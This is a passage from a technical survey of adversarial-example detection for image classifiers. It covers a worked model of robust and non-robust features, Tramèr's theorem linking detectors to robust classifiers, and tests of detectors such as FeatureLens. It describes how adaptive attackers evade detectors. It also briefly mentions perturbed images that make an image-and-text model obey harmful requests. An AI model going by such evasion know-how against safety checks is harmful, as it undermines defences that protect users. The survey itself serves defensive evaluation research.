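The detector rejected nearly all of these inputs before the attack, because the classifier labelled them correctly but the robust feature indicated the wrong label. The attacker shifts the weak features so that the classifier agrees with the robust feature on the wrong label. The attack fails on every input that the system originally accepted and labelled correctly, so the attack success ratio, which counts only those inputs, is zero.

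The cost falls on ordinary inputs. The detector rejects them whenever either the robust feature or the classifier is wrong, but not both:

0.983 × 0.05 + 0.017 × 0.95 = 6.5%.

The system accepts and correctly labels 0.983 × 0.95 = 93.4% of ordinary inputs, and this is also its robust accuracy with detection.

| Detector and attack | Accepted, right label | Accepted, wrong label | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
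| Other weak features, no attack | 96.6% | 0.03% | 3.3% |
| Other weak features, only the classifier's features shifted | 1.7% | 1.7% | 96.7% |
| Other weak features, both sets shifted | 0.03% | 96.6% | 3.3% |
| Robust feature, no attack | 93.4% | 0.1% | 6.5% |
| Robust feature, weak features shifted | 1.6% | 4.9% | 93.5% |

The detector's features must differ from the classifier's and also resist change within the perturbation budget. Both detectors use features that the classifier ignores and catch nearly every attack aimed at the classifier alone, but only the one that uses the robust feature still works when the attacker knows about the detector.

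A designer who has a robust feature could also use it to classify. A classifier that returns the sign of the robust feature answers on every input and is right on 95% of them, with or without an attack. The system with the detector reaches only 93.4%. It accepts an input only when the primary classifier's label matches the robust feature, so it gives the same answers as the robust classifier but withholds some of them. Letting the primary classifier use all 900 weak features raises the figure only to 94.9%.

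No other combination of classifier and detector can exceed 95% on this task. Lowering all the weak features of any +1 input by 0.2 produces a possible −1 input with the same robust feature. To be correct on the −1 input, the system must accept it and answer −1, but then the change is a successful attack on the +1 input. The system can therefore protect only one input in each such pair. It does best by protecting the one whose label matches the robust feature, and the two match 95% of the time.

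The detector's one advantage is that, when there is no attack, 99.9% of the answers it lets through are correct, compared with 95% for the robust classifier. That could justify rejecting 6.5% of inputs if a human reviewer can handle them. If every input were attacked, however, the reviewer would receive 93.5% of all inputs.

### How training selects the features

Ordinary training would not normally produce a detector that relies on the robust feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for classifiers that use a weighted sum of the features and are trained with a standard method, the soft-margin support vector machine. Ordinary training gives a classifier with more than 99% accuracy on unchanged inputs and less than 1% under attack. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and accuracy is 95% in both conditions. The proof assumes weak features slightly stronger than those used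 here, with a mean of at least 0.133 when there are 900 of them. It doesn't cover detectors, but training a detector only for accuracy also favors any pattern that helps.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) found a similar effect in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructs them. He made 70 of the features 30 times weaker than the other 30. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings he tried, whereas with ordinary training it dropped none in two of them. The result is clear partly because the difference in strength was so large. He cautions that it comes from a toy model and needs testing on real networks.

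Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real images, using a simple classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were barely related to the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose relation to the label was weaker than a certain threshold. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they supplied only the most predictive pixels. This works only if each pixel is a feature in its own right, which is rarely true of more complex images such as photographs.

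### Independent features

The calculation assumes that the detector and the classifier use separate features whose random parts are independent. This assumption does not hold for real images. Models trained on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so a detector network may share many features with the classifier even if its designer did not intend it to.

Even partial overlap makes the detector much less effective. Suppose the classifier also uses 225 of the detector's 450 weak features. An unaware attacker who shifts only the classifier's features now reverses half of the detector's evidence too. The detector's average then has mean zero, so it is about equally likely to be positive or negative. About 50% of the altered inputs get past the detector with the wrong label, compared with 1.7% when the feature sets were separate.

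Robust and non-robust features are also hard to separate. Springer and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 suggested that the two are entangled, and they found stronger evidence on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine classes. The fixed-target network scored between 21.8% and 24.4% in the same test on these photographs, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing. So although the worked model rules it out, an attacker may be able to weaken a detector that relies on large visible patterns by changing small, fragile parts of those patterns.

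Correlation among the weak features would change the percentages but need not stop the attack. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a version of the task with normally distributed features and any pattern of correlation. Shifting one class's inputs by twice the class mean still gives them the other class's distribution, if the budget allows so large a move. Correlation has more effect on which directions are fragile. In their analysis, a classifier is vulnerable to changes that are small by the attacker's measure but large compared with the natural variation in the data.

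### A known budget

The robust feature is robust only because the attacker's budget is limited to 0.2. With a budget larger than 1, the attacker could reverse the feature's sign and defeat both detectors. The weak features become less reliable gradually as the budget grows. An attacker who shifts both sets gets 25% of inputs accepted with the wrong label at a budget of 0.1, and 73% at 0.15.

Real attackers can exceed the budget a designer planned for. Image networks' robustness declines steadily as the budget grows, without the sharp limit at 1. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), adversarial training gave a CIFAR-10 network 46.95% accuracy under attack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

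Whether a feature is robust depends on how the change is measured as well as on its size. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) study the same task with an attacker whose budget limits L1 distance, the sum of all the absolute changes. This attacker can turn the robust feature from +1 to −1 with a total of 2, while reversing the average of 450 weak features typically takes about 45, so the "robust" feature is now the more fragile one. Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier for this task has an error of at least 50% when averaged over this attack and the L∞ attack, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

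A detector that compares the weak-feature classifier with the robust feature can help here. The system's robust accuracy with detection is 93.4% against the L∞ attack and 93.2% against the L1 attack, because each attack can reverse one side of the comparison but rarely both. The L1 attacker can still force the system to reject nearly everything, and an attacker allowed to make both changes at once gets the wrong label accepted on 98.3% of inputs. Combining features with different weaknesses therefore helps only if the attacker can't exploit both weaknesses together.

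### Simple rules and overlapping classes

Both detectors only compare two signs, while a real detector may be a large network. A large network would do no better on the weak features, because the altered inputs have exactly the distribution of the other class, so no rule can tell them apart from real inputs of that class. But this argument requires the two classes to overlap once the attacker has used the budget, and classes in real image collections do not appear to overlap in this way.

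In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between each image and the nearest one with a different label. The smallest L∞ distance in the CIFAR-10 training set was 0.212, or about 54 steps out of 255, while adversarial changes are usually limited to 8. They prove that when classes are this far apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible member is perfectly accurate and robust. They conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in Tsipras and colleagues' task is not inherent in image classification.

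This is a good reason not to apply the 95% ceiling to photographs. It doesn't show how to find the ideal classifier, which would require knowing every image that could belong to each class. The measurements also cover only finite collections, and Yang and colleagues had to set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images in two of the four. In their own CIFAR-10 tests, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled 99.84% of the training images, but only 83.51% of new images and 43.51% of new images under attack. An attacker can't turn a photograph of a frog into a real photograph of a truck within the usual limit on changes to the image, but may still change the features that a trained detector measures.

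The worked model also overstates how well non-robust features predict the label, since its 900 weak features together are right 99.9% of the time. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) calls the original task "somewhat misleading" for this reason and proposes a variant in which neither robust nor non-robust features predict the label perfectly. This variant is closer to the image experiments, where networks trained only on non-robust features did much worse than networks trained on the original photographs. A real classifier that also relies on robust features may be harder to fool than the one in the model.

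The worked model also favors the detector, because it includes a feature that is right 95% of the time and stays that accurate under attack. Real robust models are much less accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the 38 robust models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 66.61% accuracy on unchanged images and 32.12% under attack. Compared with the detector in the worked model, a detector built on one of these would reject more unchanged images, miss more attacks, or both.

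## A theorem linking detection to classification

The 95% limit in the worked model holds only for that artificial task. A theorem that Tramèr published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022 applies to any set of images and any detector, whatever features it uses. He showed how to turn a detector that withstands every change up to a distance ε into a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2. The classifier would be far too slow to use, but it lets researchers compare detectors with robust classifiers, which they have tested more thoroughly.

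### Robust risk with detection

Tramèr treats the primary classifier and the detector as a single function, f_det, which returns either a label or ⊥, the symbol for a rejection. The *robust risk with detection* is the share of images on which this combined system fails against the best possible attack:

R_det(ε) = E[ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f_det(x) ≠ y or f_det(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ].

Here x is the unchanged image, y its correct label, x̂ an altered version and d the chosen distance. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Rejecting the unchanged image counts as a failure. The robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus the risk.

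An ordinary classifier f_clf can't reject anything, so its robust risk is simply the share of images for which some allowed change produces a wrong label:

R_clf(ε) = E[ max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f_clf(x̂) ≠ y } ].

Suppose a system with a detector has an ordinary error of α, counting rejected unchanged images as errors, and a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Then the theorem guarantees that there is a classifier with an ordinary error of at most α and a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2.

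Tramèr illustrates the point with two invented claims about CIFAR-10 that are equivalent if computing time is ignored. One is for a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the other is for a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. Specialists would doubt the first claim because the best comparable classifier reached about 79%. The second is harder to judge, and many would find it more believable because detection seems easier.

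### Building a classifier from a detector

The slow classifier handles an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

1. Run the system with the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search every image within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

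If the original system is robust at distance ε on a photograph x of a frog, it labels x "frog" and either rejects each altered version within ε or labels it "frog" too. Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the system accepts x̂, it must label x̂ "frog", because x̂ is within ε of x.

If the system rejects x̂, the search looks for an accepted image x′ nearby. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is itself at most ε/2 from the photograph. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third, so

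d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The system is robust at this distance, so the label of x′ must also be "frog". The search always finds at least one accepted image, because the original photograph is within ε/2 of x̂. The slow classifier therefore correctly labels every version of the photograph within ε/2. The same reasoning applies to every image on which the original system is robust, so the classifier's robust risk is at most β.

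The proof relies only on distances, so it holds whether an attack changes non-robust features of the data or exploits a flaw in one network.

The search in the second step makes the classifier impractical. For a detector that is robust at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the search covers up to 9^3072 images, because each of the 3072 colour values can move up to 4 steps either way. A gradient search would be much faster, but with a neural network it is not guaranteed to find an accepted image. The construction does use the finished detector unchanged, so it needs no extra training data.

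### The analogy with error-correcting codes

Engineers use the same argument to protect messages against transmission errors. In a simple code, the sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. This code can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one. Suppose the receiver gets 001. If noise can flip only one digit, the sender must have sent 000, so the receiver can correct the error. If noise can flip up to two, the sender could have sent either 000 or 111, so the receiver can detect the error but not correct it.

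In Tramèr's analogy, the unchanged photographs are the valid messages and the attacker's change is the noise. Detection works as long as the noise can't turn one valid message into another. Correction also requires the damaged message to stay closer to the original than to any other valid message, so correction can tolerate only half as much noise.

### Building a detector from a classifier

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise, it returns the classifier's label for x̂.

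Suppose an attacker changes a frog photograph by at most ε, the classifier labels the altered image "truck", and the detector accepts it. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it, so the image halfway between the photograph and the altered image must also be labeled "truck". But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of the photograph, where a robust classifier returns "frog". The attack is therefore impossible on any photograph for which the classifier is robust at ε/2.

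Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but the proof requires a halfway image to exist. If the distance is the number of changed pixels, two images that differ in one pixel have no image halfway between them, and the proof fails. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, prove a more general version for distances such as L2 and L∞, where there is always a halfway point. They also show that the factor of two can't be improved in general, because no detector can beat it on some simple data sets.

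Unlike the first theorem, the converse involves a loss of accuracy on unchanged images. The new detector rejects an unchanged image whenever a change of up to ε/2 would alter the classifier's label, so its accuracy on unchanged images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for two networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a fast form of adversarial training. One reached 62.12% accuracy under attack at 4/255, and the other, trained for the larger budget, reached 42.43% at 8/255. If these measurements are close to the worst case, the first network would yield a slow detector with about 62% robust accuracy at 8/255, roughly 20 points more than the second network, which rejects nothing. But the detector would accept and correctly label only about 62% of unchanged images, while the second network labels 79.81%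 of them correctly.

Chen and colleagues built a practical version that replaces the exhaustive search with a gradient search. They searched only within 1.4/255, to avoid rejecting more than about 5% of the unchanged images that the classifier labelled correctly. The converse requires searching within 4/255 for a budget of 8/255. Against attacks designed for it, their best system had a robust accuracy with detection of 57% at 8/255 and 22% at 16/255.

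They also criticise the measure because it counts rejecting a barely altered image as a success. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one published detector scored 75.50% at a budget of 0.4. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected some version that differed from the original by no more than 0.02. Chen and colleagues' theorem can take this into account. If the system must correctly label, rather than reject, every image altered by up to a share s of the budget ε, the underlying classifier has to be robust at (1 + s)ε/2. This is half the budget when s = 0, as in Tramèr's converse, and three quarters when s = ½. When s = 1 it is the full budget, so the option to reject brings no benefit.

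### Turning published results into comparable claims

Few papers on detectors report robust accuracy with detection. Many give the false rejection rate (false positives), the share of adversarial examples that the detector accepts (false negatives) and the classifier's ordinary error. Tramèr combines them in a bound:

robust risk with detection ≤ false positives + false negatives + ordinary error.

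These are the three ways the system can fail, so the sum of their rates is at least the total failure rate. The sum may exceed the total, because an unchanged image that the classifier mislabels and the detector rejects counts twice. A paper's implied claim may therefore be even stronger than the bound suggests.

Raghuram and colleagues (2021), for example, reported a CIFAR-10 detector with at most 20% false positives and 19% false negatives at an L2 budget of 4.0, and a classifier with 5% ordinary error. The bound gives a robust accuracy with detection of at least 100 − 20 − 19 − 5 = 56%. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget.

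Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2019) claimed 75% for their detector at an L2 budget of 2.9 on the same images. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, that budget changes each colour value by about 13 steps out of 255. If the detector worked as claimed, the theorem would turn it into a classifier, though possibly a very slow one, with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45. The best known robust accuracy at 1.45 was 30%.

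Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of more detailed photographs. He could include only papers that reported suitable figures, since an AUC alone doesn't yield a useful bound. For 12 of the 14, the claims implied a more robust classifier than the best then available. He describes these implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, which is true of most but not all. One ImageNet detector implied a robust accuracy of 76% when the best classifier had 30%, but another implied only 7% when the best had 5%.

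He attributes the inflated claims mainly to weak testing. Most of the papers showed that a detector caught a few fixed attacks and concluded that it would catch others. Even some attacks designed with the detector in mind were probably too weak. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues reported at most 5% false negatives at an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

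### Newer classifiers

Tramèr's comparison figures date from 2022, and robust classifiers have improved since. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28% at 8/255. This set a record that still stood in Bunzel's review of July 2026, which includes no CIFAR-10 model newer than 2024. They reasoned that adversarially trained networks still respond weakly to non-robust features, so they replaced internal values close to their average with the average itself. The same method raised the L2 record at a budget of 0.5 from 84.97% to 87.28%.

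These records are for different budgets from those in Tramèr's survey, but they can still settle several cases. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a classifier's robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The table lists each of his CIFAR-10 cases by the detector's authors.

| Detector | Budget claimed | Implied classifier | Best classifier in 2022 | Compared with newer classifiers |
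|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu (2019) | L∞ 4/255 | 96% at 2/255 | 85% | Still higher |
| Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) | L∞ 8/255 | 66% at 4/255 | 79% | Lower, as in 2022 |
| Lee and colleagues (2018) | L∞ 20/255 | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | Still higher |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) | L∞ 26/255 | 80% at 13/255 | 44% | Still higher |
| Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2020) | L2 1.7 | 90% at 0.85 | 66% | Still higher |
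| Feinman and colleagues (2017) | L2 2.7 | 43% at 1.35 | 36% | Uncertain |
| Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2019) | L2 2.9 | 75% at 1.45 | 30% | Probably still higher |
| Raghuram and colleagues (2021) | L2 4.0 | 56% at 2.0 | 10% | Probably still higher |

The claims of 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255 exceed the record at the smaller budget of 8/255. The gap at equal budgets is probably much wider, because accuracy falls quickly beyond 8/255. The network in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* lost almost 14 points between 8/255 and 12/255. The claim of 90% at an L2 budget of 0.85 also exceeds the record of 87.28% at 0.5.

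Accuracy on unchanged images is enough to judge Ma and Liu's detector. The highest such accuracy for any robust model in Bunzel's L∞ comparison for CIFAR-10 is 95.23%, so none of those models could have 96% accuracy under attack, even with a tiny perturbation budget.

For the last three detectors in the table, there are no 2025 or 2026 classifier results at matching perturbation budgets. In 2023, Chen and colleagues put the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 67%, and the record has since risen by about eight points. A similar gain at an L2 budget of 1.35 would match the robust accuracy implied by Feinman and colleagues' results. The accuracies implied by the other two detectors were at least 45 points above the best classifier, and the newer results give no reason to expect so large an improvement. Tramèr's conclusion therefore still holds for most of the CIFAR-10 detectors, but may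 no longer hold for one.

### Certified detectors and classifiers

*Certified* systems allow a comparison that doesn't depend on how strong an attack is. Each image that such a system counts as robust comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change to it within the budget will succeed.

Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 classifier from Zhang, Chen and others (2020) with a certified detector from Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021). The classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice these budgets, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. Both pairs are close to what the theorem and its converse would predict. The detector is also fast enough to use.

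The match is suggestive but consists of only two comparisons. Tramèr also considers the theorem less informative for certified systems, because with unlimited time, anyone could certify a classifier by checking every allowed version of an image. A slow classifier with much better certified accuracy would therefore not be very surprising.

A certified classifier also gives a fast, approximate version of the converse construction. The system accepts an image if it can certify that the label stays the same within ε/2, and otherwise rejects it. This is safe, but it may reject images whose label doesn't change within ε/2, because certification sometimes fails for them.

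### Limits of the theorem

The theorem links the difficulty of detection to that of classification, but it does not prove that detection is impossible. Most researchers assume that robust classification is possible because people can do it. Even with current classifiers, letting the system reject inputs can roughly double the perturbation budget it withstands, if users can accept lower accuracy on unchanged images.

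The theorem also does not account for computing time. A fast detector might exist for a task where every robust classifier is slow, so proofs that robust classifiers take too long to train do not carry over to detectors. Proofs that apply to every classifier, however slow, do carry over, such as Tsipras and colleagues' proof that accuracy and robustness conflict in their artificial task. If that conflict limits classifiers at a budget of ε, it must also limit detectors at 2ε. Tramèr's paper gives the detector budget as ε/2, apparently by mistake, since his theorem supports only 2ε.

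The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. This excludes adversarial patches, where the attacker may change one small region of the image in any way. Suppose the size of a change is the number of pixels in the smallest square that covers it. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels in one corner of a CIFAR-10 photograph has size 25, and so does a second patch in the opposite corner. Together they need a square covering all 1,024 pixels, far more than the 50 that the triangle inequality would allow. An image within reach of x̂ may therefore differ from the original image by much more than the detector can handle, and the proof fails.

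Finally, the theorem concerns worst-case attackers, so it implies nothing about classification when a paper claims only to catch a particular list of attacks. Tramèr treats published results against fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case, which is fair only when the paper presents its detector as a general defence.

### From the proof to a judgement about claims

Tramèr proves that an extraordinary detector implies an extraordinary classifier. He infers from this, without presenting it as proven, that such a detector probably doesn't work as claimed. The inference would fail if robust classifiers were easy to build when allowed to run slowly, because an inefficient classifier with record accuracy would then be unremarkable, and so would the detector that implies it.

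He gives reasons to doubt that such a route exists. Other researchers have proved that, for one artificial task, greater robustness requires more training data, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is with new images. The slow classifier also does its extra computing only when it classifies an input, which should help less than unlimited computing during training.

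Later evidence makes the role of computing power less clear. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports that robustness improves with larger networks and more training images. Its best model used 300 million synthetic images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, so computing power can partly make up for a shortage of real photographs. But this raised the record by only about three points, to 74%. The paper estimates that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, even with unlimited data. Computing power helps, but not nearly enough to make a sudden gain of 45 points believable.

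Stronger attacks later defeated some of the earlier detectors in the survey, which also supports the inference. The further a claim exceeds the best classifier's accuracy, the more doubt it deserves. A claim a few points higher might reflect ordinary progress, but one that more than doubles that accuracy needs a much stronger test before anyone relies on it.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, applied it to a defence that rejects inputs near a boundary and trains on the unlabelled test images before answering. They reported 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and noted that this was below the "theoretical upper bound" of 79%. The 79% is Tramèr's measurement of the best classifier at 4/255, not a proven limit. It also comes from a much stronger model than the small ResNet-20 they used, which reached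 only 44.8% at 8/255 with ordinary adversarial training. A stricter check would compare their defence with a ResNet-20 trained for 4/255. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover their defence, because it assumes a fixed system and theirs changes with each batch of test images.

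## Tests in which the attacker does not know of the detector

Most of the detectors in Tramèr's survey got their good results in tests where the attacker did not know of the detector. In such a test, researchers run an existing attack on the primary classifier and count how many of the altered images the detector rejects. Detectors have done well in these tests since 2017, sometimes even against attacks they were not trained on.

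### A detector attached to the classifier

A neural network processes an image in layers, each computing new values from those of the previous layer. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small second network to one of these layers to estimate the probability that the input is adversarial.

They first trained a 32-layer classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and it labelled 91.3% of the test photographs correctly. They then ran one attack on all 45,000 training photographs, froze the classifier's weights and trained the detector to tell the originals from the altered copies. They tried attaching the detector at five positions in the classifier, and a middle layer worked best for most attacks. They think this is because that layer has extracted some abstract features but still keeps the image's full resolution.

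The detector was right on more than 80% of images for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and on more than 90% for attacks that cut it below 10%. This surprised Metzen and colleagues because people could not see the changes to the images.

These figures are accuracies on a test set of half ordinary and half altered images, so they don't give a separate false rejection rate. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the detector rejects 10% of ordinary images and misses 10% of altered ones, or that it rejects no ordinary images and misses 20% of altered ones. The altered half also includes images that the classifier still labelled correctly, which a detector doesn't need to catch.

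On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, accuracy was at least 85% except against an iterative attack with a small L2 budget, where the detector did no better than chance. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget recognised the small changes with 78% accuracy, so the changes were detectable and the first detector had failed to learn how to detect them.

Metzen and colleagues also tested each detector on attacks it had not been trained on. Detectors trained on a ten-step iterative attack similar to projected gradient descent also recognised the one-step fast gradient sign method, but the reverse did not hold. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest class boundary, did poorly on other attacks, but on ImageNet they did well on all of them. Detectors trained on small changes usually recognised larger ones from the same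 attack, while detectors trained on large changes often missed small ones.

### Statistical tests and an extra class

In the same month, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tried to detect attacks without looking inside the classifier. They compared a batch of suspicious inputs with a batch of ordinary ones, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

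MMD = max over f of [ average of f on batch 1 − average of f on batch 2 ],

where f ranges over a family of smooth functions. If both batches come from the same source, no such function should have very different averages on the two. Resampling the data shows how large a gap chance alone would produce. The test raises an alarm when a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and it accordingly passed about 95% of ordinary batches.

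For most attacks, the test needed only 50 adversarial examples to detect the attack in all 200 repetitions. On MNIST digits, it needed 100 examples to detect JSMA, an attack that changes only about 20 pixels. Even with 500 examples, it couldn't reliably detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel. The fast gradient sign attack it detected with 50 examples changed each pixel by 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 70 steps out of 255, far more than the 8 steps usual for CIFAR-10.

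A batch test can't identify which inputs to reject, and it becomes less reliable when an attacker mixes a few adversarial examples with many ordinary inputs. It also reacts to harmless changes. The discrepancy was 0.60 for the fast gradient sign examples but 1.02 for digits that Grosse and colleagues had blurred. *USAD* (2026) is a method of this kind, and its experiments also use sets of 50 adversarial examples.

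Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier so that it could judge single inputs. They made adversarial examples using an ordinary network, then trained a new one on batches that were two-thirds ordinary digits and one-third adversarial examples. The new network put about 0.5% of ordinary digits in the extra class, and its accuracy was between 98.0% and 98.8%, down from 99.2%.

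The new network rejected 99.9% of fast gradient sign examples and 83.8% of JSMA examples. Grosse and colleagues had computed these attacks on the new network itself, so the attacker was not entirely unaware of the detector. When they made the JSMA examples on a separate network without the extra class, the new network rejected 97% of them and mislabelled 2.7%, down from 16.2%.

Training again generalised in only one direction. A network trained to reject JSMA examples also rejected 96.6% of fast gradient sign examples at a perturbation size of 0.275, but only 77.2% at 0.1. A network trained on fast gradient sign examples rejected 9.6% of JSMA examples and mislabelled the other 90.4%.

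### FeatureLens

FeatureLens is a much simpler detector, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, describe as independent of the classifier it protects. It never consults the classifier, and reduces each image to 51 measurements:

- nine describe spatial frequencies, such as how much of the image consists of fine detail;
- 39 describe changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, including a 36-part count of their directions;
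- one measures how much of the image consists of edges, and one measures its texture;
- one measures the distance from a reference set of ordinary images, using the maximum mean discrepancy.

A small standard classifier then decides whether the image is adversarial. Yang, Liu and colleagues tried a support vector machine, a neural network with two small hidden layers, and XGBoost with 100 decision trees. The models have between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters.

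The tests used three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a successful change by minimising a specially designed loss. They also used DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of altered ImageNet photographs. Each of the four sources supplied 3,000 adversarial images, and the researchers added 3,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the accuracy of the XGBoost version.

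| Training attack | Tested on the same attack | Average over other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.75% | 92.43% |
| PGD | 99.85% | 94.72% |
| C&W | 99.70% | 95.49% |
| DAmageNet | 99.50% | 98.08% |

The averages are slightly inflated because one of the "other" test sets is a mixture that includes the training attack. The paper says that the researchers kept the DAmageNet collection for testing only, but also reports results for detectors trained on it.

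The weakest result came from the neural-network version trained on C&W, which reached 86.17% accuracy on DAmageNet. It was 99.5% accurate under its training conditions, so it wrongly rejected at most 1% of ordinary images there. If that rate stayed the same on DAmageNet, it missed more than a quarter of the adversarial images.

Its AUC on DAmageNet was nevertheless 99.19%. The adversarial images still scored higher than nearly all the ordinary ones, but many fell below a threshold that suited the training attack. At that AUC, a threshold that rejected 5% of ordinary images could miss at most about 16% of the adversarial ones. Many designers set the threshold on ordinary images, and doing so here would have recovered much of the loss. Readers can't check this directly because FeatureLens's main results are accuracy, AUC and a related score, with no false rejection rate.

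Yang, Liu and colleagues also tested detection on images altered to make an image-and-text model obey harmful requests. Detection accuracy rose from 86.82% when the attack had a budget of 16/255 to 98.20% when the size of the change was unlimited. As in the earlier studies, larger changes were easier to detect.

The two theorems offered in support of the results add little. The first states that the total change in the 51 measurements is at least as large as the change in two of them. This is true by definition, and an attacker could keep both of those measurements the same. The second constructs a straight boundary that separates one ordinary image from its altered version. Such a boundary exists for any two different points, and the proof uses a different one for each pair, so it does not show that a single detector can separate the two images in every pair.

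Every attack in the published tests of FeatureLens was aimed at another model and took no account of the detector's 51 measurements.

### Other attacks, other data and false rejections

Several detectors have generalised better than those of 2017. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) started from the idea that an attack changes non-robust features and leaves robust ones mostly intact. They calculated how much each of the 64 units near the end of a CIFAR-10 classifier contributed to the score of each of the ten classes. A small network then used the resulting 640 numbers to detect adversarial examples.

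The detector's AUC was 96.6% on attacks included in its training set and 96.5% on attacks excluded from it. But only one combination of attack and distance was excluded at a time, so when PGD with an L2 budget was excluded, PGD with another distance could remain in the training set. The paper leaves tests against attacks adapted to the detector for future work.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which a detector trained only on PGD was evaluated without retraining on C&W, AutoAttack and two other attacks across three datasets. The AUC remained high, and the paper concludes that the detector does not depend only on patterns specific to PGD.

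The choice of training attacks affects what such results mean. *NeuroTrace* (2026) describes a detector that examines a graph of the computations a classifier performs on an input. One version trained on a mixture of all the CIFAR-10 attacks in the test, and according to the paper, its results don't establish that it can handle arbitrary attacks. In a harder test, the detector trained on attacks with full access to the classifier and then faced attacks without that access. The test was also run the other way round, and accuracy was generally above 96%.

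High detection rates are of little use if the detector also rejects many ordinary images, because a designer can always catch more attacks by rejecting more inputs of every kind. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed a test based on how a classifier's scores respond to random noise. According to Fidel and colleagues, a version trained on PGD with an L∞ budget caught 99.1% of examples from that attack and rejected 0.2% of ordinary images. Against PGD with an L2 budget, the figures were 96.1% and 1%. The detector did worst on both measures against C&W, catching 91.6% of attacks and rejecting 4.8% of ordinary images.

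Two recent papers fix the false rejection rate first, which makes comparisons easier. *NeuroTrace* reports how many attacks its detector catches when it rejects 1% of ordinary inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* uses a 2% target and varies the attack and the dataset in turn. Changing the dataset matters because a threshold that rejects 2% of ordinary inputs in one dataset may reject a different share in another.

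Zhang and colleagues compared their certified detector with one based on an earlier method, whose false rejection rate rose rapidly as the perturbation budget grew. One version of their detector caught nearly every attack within its L2 budget, while another caught slightly fewer but rejected substantially fewer ordinary images.

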